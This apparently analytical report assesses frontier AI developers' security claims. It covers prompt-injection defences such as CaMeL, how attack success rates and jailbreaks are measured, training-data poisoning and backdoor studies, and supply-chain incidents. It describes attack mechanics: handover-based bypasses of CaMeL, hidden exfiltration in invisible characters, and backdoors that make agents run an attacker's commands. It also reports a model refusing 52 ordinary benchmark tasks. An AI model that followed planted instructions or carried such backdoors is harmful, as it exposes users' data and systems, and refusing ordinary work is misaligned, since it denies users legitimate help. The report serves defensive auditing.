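| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

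The three older models completed about half as many tasks with CaMeL as without it. The drop was much smaller for the two newer ones. Fable 5 refused 52 of the ordinary tasks, perhaps because the benchmark resembles a security test, which partly explains its low figures. It completed 91.1% of the other 45 without CaMeL and 84.4% with it.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack on its own, so on this benchmark CaMeL lowered its usefulness by 13 percentage points with no measured gain in security. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this doesn't make the model immune, since adaptive attackers have had some success against every frontier model in a large-scale test. CaMeL's advantage is that its protection doesn't depend on the attacker's wording. The researchers switched off CaMeL's rules about recipients and readers, so the results measure only the protection from fixing the plan in advance.

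All the attacks that got past CaMeL exploited a handover between agents. One agent fetched hostile text and included it in a request to another agent, which treated the whole request as its user's instructions. A buyer could therefore get a product that protects each of its agents but still follows instructions in a stranger's text. Peters-Gill and colleagues prevented this by sending fetched text through a separate channel. No attack then succeeded, but GPT-5.5 completed only 66.0% of the ordinary tasks.

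*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger loss of usefulness. In an adapted run of CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. SecureClaw, a rival design that lets the model see results and adjust, completed 59. The comparison comes from SecureClaw's developers, and CaMeL is sensitive to its setup. Its planner writes the program before seeing any results, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a description of what each tool returns before CaMeL performed reasonably.

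Agents that operate a screen, as Atlas does, also lose much of their performance under this defense. The planner can't see the screen, so in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had it write a program with a branch for each thing that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie banner. Their agent kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. An attacker could still disguise an advertisement as a cookie banner and lead the agent to a malicious website, because the plan already included clicking on cookie banners.

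Some requests don't suit a fixed plan. If a user says "do what this email asks", the steps depend on the email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which tested a related design on banking tasks, found that some kinds of task require developers to relax the defences. Developers using its programming language must mark each place where they do this, which would make an auditor's work easier.

### Six patterns for narrower agents

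Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that anyone can make a general-purpose agent reliably secure with current language models. They recommend building agents for specific jobs and making it impossible for untrusted text to trigger a harmful action once an agent has read it. They describe six patterns for doing this.

| Pattern | How it works | What it gives up or leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Most of the model's flexibility |
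| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | Hostile text can still change the content of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | A hostile document can distort its own answer |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and has tools, and another reads untrusted text without tools | The reading model can return false information |
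| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Hostile text can still change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | The reply can't take the removed details into account |

One suggested design for CV screening has a separate model read each CV and fill in a fixed form with details such as years of experience and highest degree. The tool then ranks the forms. A line hidden in a CV can still improve that candidate's form, but it can't damage another candidate's. The recruiter doesn't get free-form written comparisons of the candidates, which would need another layer of protection.

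An email assistant loses little from a fixed plan, because its choice of actions rarely needs to depend on strangers' messages. But a hostile email could still make the assistant look up sensitive information and hide it in a reply in invisible characters, which even a careful user who approves every message might miss. Securing a coding agent restricts it more. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, the agent sees only a strictly formatted description of outside code, with method names of perhaps 30 characters at most, and can't read the documentation that human programmers rely on. The researchers recommend combining design patterns, since no single one is likely to cover every threat.

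### A limit of the technology, and a choice about powers

Developers can fairly answer that nobody knows how to build a language model that isn't vulnerable to prompt injection. OpenAI says so openly, and Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* that experts call the risk "a feature not a bug". A successful injection alone therefore doesn't prove neglect.

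However, the developer, not the technology, decides what an agent may do by default after it reads a stranger's text, and many customers never change those permissions. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges that decisions about tool access and delegation can limit these weaknesses or make them worse. OpenAI shipped Atlas despite understanding this trade-off. In its December 2025 account of the product, it wrote that the agent works in the same space as the user, with the same context and data, and that the agent's usefulness makes it a more valuable target.

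More training alone is unlikely to make such powers safe. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the tricks fraudsters use on people. A plausible request from a supposed colleague contains no obvious command for a model to learn to reject. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* warns customers about riskier ways of building an agent. The advice is useful, but it leaves customers to make their agents safer, which the maker should be responsible for under secure by design.

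How much blame a developer deserves depends on what else it could have done. Foerster and colleagues believe that their January 2026 design was the first to bring this kind of isolation to agents that operate a screen, and the agent lost much of its performance as a result. So it would be unfair to call OpenAI negligent for leaving that isolation out of Atlas in 2025. But requiring the user's approval before the agent sends an email needed no new research, and it would have given the user a chance to stop the resignation letter in OpenAI's test.

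Claim 1 therefore depends on whether a product ships with powers that this weakness makes unsafe. An agent fails if, by default, it reads text that strangers can write and can send out private data or take some other serious action without a fixed rule or human approval in between. Training the model to resist more attacks doesn't change that result. A customer who adds the dangerous power after a clear warning takes on much of the responsibility.

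### What to ask for

Three documents would let a buyer or auditor check most of this:

- A data-flow diagram. It should show every source of text the model reads, who can write to each source, which tools the model can use afterwards, and where ordinary software checks an action. If the product has several agents, it should also show whether text that one agent fetches can reach another as an instruction.
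- The default permissions for the exact version on offer. These should cover what the agent can read, send, change and buy before the customer touches any setting, and whether it loses any of those powers after reading outside text.
- A list of the actions that need a person's approval. It should say what the person sees before approving, such as the actual recipient and the full message, and how many requests a normal day's work produces. If the answer is fifty, people will probably soon approve them without reading.

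## Measuring how well a model resists attack

Fixed rules limit what a fooled model can do. Claim 2 is about how easily an attacker can fool it. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish attack success rates, but those rates depend heavily on the test conditions, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed.

### How a robustness test works

To test whether an email agent resists prompt injection, a tester gives the agent an ordinary task, such as summarising the inbox, and gives an attacker a goal, such as making the agent forward a month of private messages to an outside address. The attacker hides an instruction in one of the emails, and the attack succeeds if the agent forwards the messages. The attack success rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. In a jailbreak test, the attacker is the user.

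The measured success rate of attacks depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker gets. Some testers report the share of single attempts that succeed, while others let the attacker try many times at each task and count the task as lost if any attempt works. VentureBeat reported both figures from the February 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, while an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

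Those figures are for the model without extra safeguards. With safeguards on, the 200-attempt figure fell to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack worked in 200 attempts even with the safeguards off.

These safeguards are software around the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes two kinds. Probes inspect what a tool returns and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction, and a classifier (a program that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden) blocks dangerous actions. The figure with safeguards on is the relevant one for a customer of the finished product. A company that builds its own agent on the bare model may not get the same safeguards, so it needs the figure without them.

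Testers also choose how much the attacker knows. In Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, the attacker wants private details from a user's conversation but hasn't seen it, so one planted text has to work on many different conversations. Google describes this as harder than getting a model to misbehave in some general way. In Anthropic's adaptive tests, the attacker can practise on the same scenarios used in the test. If two models are equally resistant, Anthropic's method should therefore produce the higher attack success rate.

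Finally, somebody has to decide what counts as a successful attack. This is easy for the email agent, because the messages either left the company or didn't, but jailbreaks are harder to judge. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, SecurityWeek reported. Someone with a broader definition of harm could have counted the same outputs as successes.

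### Why fixed lists of old attacks flatter a model

The least expensive way to test a model is to replay a list of known attacks. This is easy to repeat, but the list is public, so people who design defences can see it. The attacks were also listed because they worked on older models, and developers have had time to train against them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how misleading such tests can be. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and chose for each the attack they thought most likely to beat it. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a batch of attacks, scored how close each came to working, and used the best to produce the next batch. The researchers also held an online contest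 with more than 500 participants.

The researchers' adaptive attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time. Two of the methods from the previous section, marking text by its source and repeating the user's task after untrusted text, had let through as few as 1% of the attacks on a fixed list, but both failed more than 95% of the time against the adaptive attack. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Of the four filters tested for spotting hostile text, three failed more than 90% of the time, and the most resistant, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time.

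MELON, one of the defences in the study, runs an agent a second time with a different request and looks for suspicious similarities in its actions. Attackers who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time through persistence alone, and those who knew exactly how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

On a selection of scenarios and defences, the human contest participants together broke every one, while the automated search broke 69%. A developer that runs only automated adaptive attacks has therefore probably underestimated its risk. Nasr and colleagues also found that the automatic graders many testers use to spot harmful output can be manipulated, so they checked their successful attacks by hand.

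Most of the 12 defences were research methods or stand-alone filters, and the researchers deliberately gave the attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort breaking it would take. The results therefore don't mean that attackers can beat every commercial agent nine times out of ten. The researchers think filters are still useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, but a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is poor evidence that a model can resist a determined attacker. At most, a test can "fail to prove that the defense is broken", and that result is meaningful only if the testers tried hard to break it.

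Even a list of recent attacks goes out of date quickly. The security firm Gray Swan runs public contests in which people attack AI agents, and it builds a benchmark from the attacks they submit. In July 2026, attackers with 15 attempts beat Claude Opus 5 on that benchmark 2.0% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September, Anthropic's reported results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%. The new attacks are probably the main reason the rate more than doubled, though Anthropic had also changed some of the conditions for outside tests.

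### What many attempts add up to

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. A developer could describe the same model as blocking 99% of attacks or as failing to stop 63% of attackers who try 100 times.

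Real models don't follow the formula very closely. The table compares the formula with the figures for Opus 4.6 and with Gray Swan's results for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | Success rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Testers measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
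| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula predicts too many successes because the attempts are not independent. Some tasks are much harder to attack than others, and an attacker who has failed 50 times at a hard one will probably fail the next time too.

In an invented example, an agent does 100 kinds of task. On 90 of them no attack ever works, and on the other 10 each attempt works 10% of the time. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts at every task, attackers will have broken only about 10 tasks, whereas the formula predicts 63. A customer who uses the agent only for the 90 safe tasks is not at risk from these attacks, but an attacker who targets one of the other 10 has a 65% chance of success within 10 attempts.

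The formula can also predict too few successes. It assumes that p stays the same, but an adaptive attacker learns from each failure. If the product is sold to the public, the attacker can practise on his own account, where the victim won't see the failures, and then send the victim only the version that worked.

Attacks on many people at once aren't independent either. Anthropic points out that an attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes without targeting anyone in particular. If the wording works on one copy of an agent, it will probably work on many others. An average success rate of 1% could mean about ten victims from every mailing, or no victims from most mailings and hundreds from one.

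A tester who sees no successful attacks in 300 independent attempts can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%, but can't conclude that it is zero. If the rate were 1%, all 300 attempts would fail about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. When no attack succeeds, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.

The Decoder reported in July that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 test scenarios. By the same rule, the attackers in that test would probably succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of similar scenarios. That is a very good result, but it doesn't prove that Anthropic has solved the problem. The 2.3% limit applies only to attackers like the ones in the test. Also, replaying one old attack 300 times gives an amount of evidence closer to that from one trial than from 300.

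### What the developers report

Anthropic describes its tests in the most detail. For the benchmark in the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan worked with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and several developers. Gray Swan took attacks from its public contests, removed duplicates and kept 1,804 that had worked well across different models. The attacks cover 37 scenarios in which an agent might leak private data, destroy files or make an unintended payment.

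Attackers beat Fable 5.1 in 0.1% of cases with one attempt and in 1.0% with 15 attempts. The agent was weakest when operating a screen, where attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% when it wrote code and 0.0% when it used other tools.

Gray Swan switched off the safeguards aimed at prompt injection but left on Anthropic's general filters for dangerous topics, which can hand a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in 23% of the test runs for Fable 5.1 and 60% of those for its predecessor, Fable 5, so Fable 5's published result mostly measures the older model. It should be much rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published when Fable 5 came out, gave a figure of under 5% of sessions.

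The handover seems to have made little difference for Fable 5.1. Attacks succeeded in one of the 1,653 runs that the older model answered and in four of the 5,471 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But with so few successes, the test could easily have missed a modest difference between the two models.

The Gray Swan benchmark is still a fixed list of attacks, and its attackers had not adapted to Fable 5.1. Anthropic warns in the same card that such lists can give "a false sense of security", and it also runs adaptive tests. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that reviewed the June card for Fable 5, reported a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. Anyone who relies on such a figure should check whether it is a share of attempts or of scenarios. If 0.41% of attempts succeed, an attacker who makes 200 independent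 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. It would be an excellent result if attacks succeeded in only 0.41% of scenarios after 200 attempts at each.

OpenAI uses a language model called GPT-Red to attack its other models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, the August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card separates two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, and GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of such attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol. In an indirect attack, the hostile text is in something the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and GPT-Red succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time. Two other versions, Terra and Luna, did slightly better, at 3.32% and 2.94%. The indirect rate is the relevant one for a buyer whose agent will read email from strangers.

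OpenAI reports that in its tests of jailbreaks seeking forbidden help with hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Instead of a refusal rate, Anthropic reports that it found no evidence of a "critical-severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or the later Claude Opus 5.5. That finding is hard to compare with other results because it depends on how Anthropic defines "critical".

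Google has published less. VentureBeat reported that Google's launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number. Google did test the model against attackers for its safety framework, but those tests did not cover prompt injection. Without a number from Google, claim 2 is unsupported for Gemini 3.

| Model | What the attacker tried | Source of the attacks | Result |
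|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Hijack an agent | Fixed list from public contests | 0.1% after 1 attempt, 1.0% after 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Override higher-ranked instructions as the user | OpenAI's attacking model | About 0.05% of attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Hijack an agent through something it reads | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% of attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | Get forbidden help with hacking | OpenAI's jailbreak tests | 8.5% of requests not refused |
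| Gemini 3 | Not applicable | Not applicable | No prompt-injection figure |

All of these models will soon be out of date, and some already have successors. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November, and Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), lists a section on prompt injection in that version's system card. A buyer should use the system card for the version on offer.

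### Why the figures don't make a league table

The table does not show whether GPT-5.6 Sol or Fable 5.1 is more secure. Depending on the row, GPT-5.6 Sol appears either twice as secure as Fable 5.1 or nearly forty times less secure, but the companies used different attackers, tasks and safeguards. A contest entry that worked on several models is also a different kind of threat from a program that practises against one.

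VentureBeat gives an example of how misleading such a comparison can be. OpenAI published a robustness score of 0.963 for one of its models, and Anthropic published an attack success rate of 31.5% for one of its own. If the OpenAI score meant that 3.7% of attacks succeeded, Anthropic's model would look more than eight times worse. But OpenAI tested known attacks in one setting, while Anthropic's attacker adapted in real time across 129 browser environments. An easier test would have made Anthropic's model look better, so a buyer who ranks developers by their published rates will favor those that test least thoroughly.

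Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison, because one outside firm ran the same scenarios on models from several companies. Attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from outside Anthropic, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The benchmark therefore provides some outside evidence about Google's models even where Google has published none.

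The comparison still has flaws. Gray Swan tested rival models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic left out models that contest participants had attacked directly, because those models tend to do worse against attacks tailored to them. Anthropic also published this version of the results, and a developer that trains on contest attacks will do better on a benchmark made from them. Even so, differences in test conditions probably don't explain most of the gap between 1.0% and 24%, because the gap is large and Anthropic's models ran without their injection-specific protections.

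### What government testers have found

A percentage doesn't show how much effort an attack takes. AISI measures effort more directly, by timing its own experts. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The experts were looking for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on a range of forbidden requests, in this case about biological weapons. They needed about 10 minutes for the older model and more than 7 hours for the newer one. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

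The time an expert needs to break a model is easier to connect to a threat model than a success rate is. Seven hours of expert work would deter a curious amateur but not a well-funded group. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can use it in minutes until the developer notices and fixes it. How quickly the developer responds may matter as much as how long the first attack took.

CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, compared Chinese and American models in September 2025. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as agents on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulated tests, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, the DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American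 models.

CAISI had no commercial stake in any of the models and was free to publish a bad result. But it is an American agency judging China's best-known AI company, so a similar finding from another country would strengthen the evidence. The result is good evidence that DeepSeek had given this problem less attention in 2025, but the models are more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about what DeepSeek offers now.

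An earlier experiment by CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, supports the case against fixed lists of attacks. In January 2025, the institute reported that the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. After its testers developed new attacks for that model, the rate rose to 81%.

### What falling rates show

Recent models resist attack better than older ones. On the same edition of Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate at 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Fable 5 (June 2026) to 4.8% for Opus 5 (July) and 1.0% for Fable 5.1 (September). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed to refuse 41% of hacking requests, compared with 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

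The reason attack success rates fell matters as much as the size of the fall, because a fall caused only by greater general ability wouldn't be evidence of a developer's priorities. General ability probably isn't the whole explanation. OpenAI credits new training techniques for Astra's improvement, and Google DeepMind (2025) reported that training Gemini on automatically generated attacks significantly lowered their success rate. Attackers also beat most of the rival frontier models on Gray Swan's benchmark at least 24% of the time, although those models are very capable too, so general ability alone evidently doesn't produce a rate of 1%.

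Progress has been uneven. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, but it scored between two older models on coding and computer-use safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test. Yet with production safeguards off, it refused malicious requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison. A model can become more resistant to prompt injection and also more willing to help a malicious user, so a buyer should ask about both.

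Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests exaggerate the danger, because real attackers usually don't know the details of the system and risk detection each time they try. This argument is reasonable for an agent that runs inside one company, with staff who read the alerts, but weaker for a browser agent sold to the public, which an attacker can study privately. Attacks can also keep working on newer models. For the browser tests in its September card, Anthropic used attacks first developed against Claude Opus 4.7, and they still worked on newer models that had no additional safeguards.

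A low average rate therefore supports claim 2 but doesn't show the most a determined attacker could do. Such an attacker will look for the setting where the agent is weakest, which for Fable 5.1 was operating a screen, and keep trying there rather than spread his attempts evenly over 37 scenarios.

The acceptable rate of successful attacks depends on how much harm one could do. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 hostile emails a year and each has a 0.1% chance of working. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%. A company might accept that risk if the worst outcome is a misleading summary of the inbox, but it shouldn't if the agent can pay invoices without approval.

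## Checking data, code, suppliers and the repair of flaws

Claim 3 is that the developer controls its training data, code and suppliers, and fixes the flaws that people report. Testing the finished model can't settle this, because a poisoned model can pass its safety tests, as the "sleeper agent" models did. Anyone judging the claim has to look instead at the developer's records and at what the developer did when something went wrong.

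The table lists the records a careful developer would hold, in roughly the order in which material reaches the product.

| What goes in | What can go wrong | Record to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone can publish a poisoned page | Address, download date and fingerprint of each page, and which training runs used it |
| Licensed and human-made data | An intruder or a dishonest worker changes it | Who wrote each item, and a fingerprint taken when they finished it |
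| Open-source libraries | An attacker releases a malicious version | A list of every component and its exact version |
| Contractors | An outside account reaches more than the job needs | Each account's permissions and the date they end |
| Build systems | Malicious code or private files get into a release | A signed statement of the code and components that produced the release |

A hash, or fingerprint, is a short string that software calculates from a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes. The integrity checks in SP 800-218A need something like a hash to compare against.

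### Poisoned web pages

Researchers used to assume that to poison a model, an attacker needed to supply a fixed share of its training text, such as 0.1%. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, which makes poisoning a frontier model look hard.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their share of the training data. The team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, the number of weights). Larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500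 poisoned documents into the training text at random. They trained 72 models in all, repeating each setting three times and varying the length of some training runs.

Each poisoned document started as ordinary text and continued with a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack was meant to make a model produce gibberish after seeing the trigger and write normally otherwise. It failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

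The same pattern appeared in post-training. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with published weights, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The number of poisoned examples mostly determined whether the attack worked, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

This is still far from an attack on a commercial product. Gibberish is mostly a nuisance, and a behaviour more useful to an attacker may take more documents to plant. The researchers also put their documents directly into the training data, whereas a real attacker would have to get them through the developer's crawler and filters. They did not test whether the behaviour planted in pretraining survives post-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour.

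### How far the 250-document result carries over

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a comment that an attacker posts under a web page would end up in training data. The researchers simulated comments on pages that a public crawler had already collected. About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Software that extracts text from pages kept 72% of the planted comments, and standard filters let through 5.5% of those. Multiplying the three gives about 0.13%, so an attacker who chose pages at random would have to try nearly 200,000 of them to get 250 documents through. The researchers think automated posting could reach that many pages.

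The filters removed most of the planted comments, but they did not detect the poison. They let through only 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments. A developer that cites its quality filters as a defence against poisoning is therefore describing a tool that discards most comment pages, whether or not they are poisoned.

Graf and colleagues also trained small models on text that favoured one company over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. Post-training on clean data removed much of the bias. The smallest model kept about 40% of it, and a model eleven times larger kept less than 15%.

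A more dangerous behaviour survived better in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted a tendency to run an attacker's command on the user's computer when a trigger appeared, then turned the models into agents using only clean post-training data. With 0.1% of the pretraining text poisoned, their largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was ordinary text in the user's request, and on 10.5% when it was an unusual string in other material the agent read. Without a trigger, the agents almost never misbehaved, and they did as well on ordinary tests as unpoisoned ones.

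That took about half a million poisoned documents. With 2,500 documents and the unusual trigger, the largest model produced the command on only 1.4% of prompts, and this was a single training run. So 250 documents may be enough to make a model write gibberish, but there is no evidence yet that so few could reliably take over an agent.

Larger models lost more of the planted bias in Graf and colleagues' experiments but kept more of the planted behaviour in Hu and colleagues'. The behaviours were very different, and the largest model in either study had 4 billion parameters, so neither trend reliably predicts what would happen in a frontier model. Hu and colleagues conclude that developers can't guarantee clean data and that checking an agent's actions before they run is a more practical defence. A developer that does well on claim 1 is therefore also less exposed to poisoning.

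### What developers publish about their defences

Frontier developers publish very little about how they protect their training data. The Frontier Model Forum's recommended security practices refer companies to Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for proving what went into a piece of software, but don't mention poisoned training data. Anthropic staff worked on both the 2025 study and Hu and colleagues' follow-up, so the company evidently takes the attack seriously. But a buyer can't learn from a paper about an attack how Anthropic defends its own models.

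*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on how frontier companies protect their internal models, suggests that they should keep an inventory of those models, and perhaps of training data. An auditor could at least check such an inventory.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed description of a filter would help attackers avoid it. But a developer can show that it keeps usable records without describing its filters. An auditor could pick 20 pages from a public web archive, ask the developer which ones it trained on, and time the answer. Without such a demonstration, a judge should mark the poisoning part of claim 3 as unsupported.

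### Data from suppliers

Developers also pay for training data written by people. The startup Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to write it for customers including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2026, a hacking group planted malicious code in LiteLLM, an open-source library that connects applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and keys from computers that installed it. It was online for only hours, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor had confirmed it was one of thousands of companies affected. In August, TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that the resulting leaks affected more than 2,500 organisations.

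A second gang claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor. According to unconfirmed reports, the data included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with Mercor and that OpenAI and Anthropic investigated.

An intruder who can steal a supplier's data may also be able to poison it by changing the files. A developer could rule out such changes by comparing the files it received with digital fingerprints taken when the experts finished their work. Meta's response limited further exposure, but Meta would need records like these to know whether it could trust the data it already had.

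### Libraries and build systems

On 31 March 2026, an attacker released a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. The automated process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications downloaded and ran it. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), that process had access to the certificate that proves an application comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole the certificate could have made malware look like ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the attacker probably hadn't obtained it, but replaced it and hired outside investigators.

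OpenAI traced the incident to two configuration mistakes. The process identified a component by a label that can later point to a different version, instead of by an exact version. It also set no minimum age for new packages. Hackread's *OpenAI Rotates macOS Certificates Following Axios Supply Chain Breach* reported that the malicious release was live for only three hours, so even a one-day minimum would have kept it out. OpenAI published its account on 10 April but did not say when it noticed the problem.

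About six weeks after the Axios attack, OpenAI disclosed another. Malware in TanStack, an open-source library, had reached two employees' devices and stolen a limited number of credentials from internal code repositories. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the company had been phasing in new safeguards since the Axios attack, and that these two devices didn't have them yet. The repositories contained signing certificates for several platforms, so OpenAI had to replace certificates again. In both cases, it found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data or altered its software.

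OpenAI deserves credit for explaining the causes, and large companies often introduce safeguards in phases. But OpenAI has less excuse for the certificates. After a scare over one signing certificate, it still had others in repositories that a compromised employee device could read. This is evidence against the claim that OpenAI controls its code and suppliers, though the repair it began after Axios would have stopped the second attack if OpenAI had finished it in time.

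LiteLLM's developers also left a repair unfinished. In May 2026, they accidentally published a file containing a master key to one of their internal tools. They noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. In October, an attacker used it to take over LiteLLM's code repositories and release another malicious version, as Martin (2026) reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. That version was online for about two hours and had about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the release, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service.

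No affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach by the time of Martin's report. This kind of attack is a good test of whether a frontier developer's list of components is useful. An accurate list lets staff quickly find every system that installed the bad version and replace its keys, rather than having to search for those systems while the attacker is already using what was stolen.

### Claude Code's exposed source

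Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, a coding agent that programmers run on their own computers. The version it released on 30 March 2026 included a source map, a file that lets anyone turn the product's scrambled code back into readable source code. Chaofan Shou, an outside security researcher, found the file the next day, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026). The leak covered about 500,000 lines of code. Anthropic withdrew the release, but people had already made more than 40,000 copies, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

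Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said that it involved no sensitive customer data or credentials. The model's weights weren't exposed either. But Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in February 2025. A release process can automatically reject a package that contains a source map, and Anthropic had 13 months after the first leak to add that check.

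Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, told Fortune that Anthropic seemed to lack the multiple checks that large companies usually require before a release. Anthropic replied that nobody had bypassed its normal release safeguards. If so, those safeguards failed to catch a mistake the company had made before, which reflects worse on its release process than one employee taking a shortcut would.

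Anthropic also accidentally published material about an unreleased model that spring, and outsiders gained access to that model. *Closing the AI Security Gap* groups these two lapses with the leak and concludes that the company's baseline security is low. Three lapses within about a month suggest weak routine controls, but they are much weaker evidence about how Anthropic checks its training data.

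### Reporting channels and bounties

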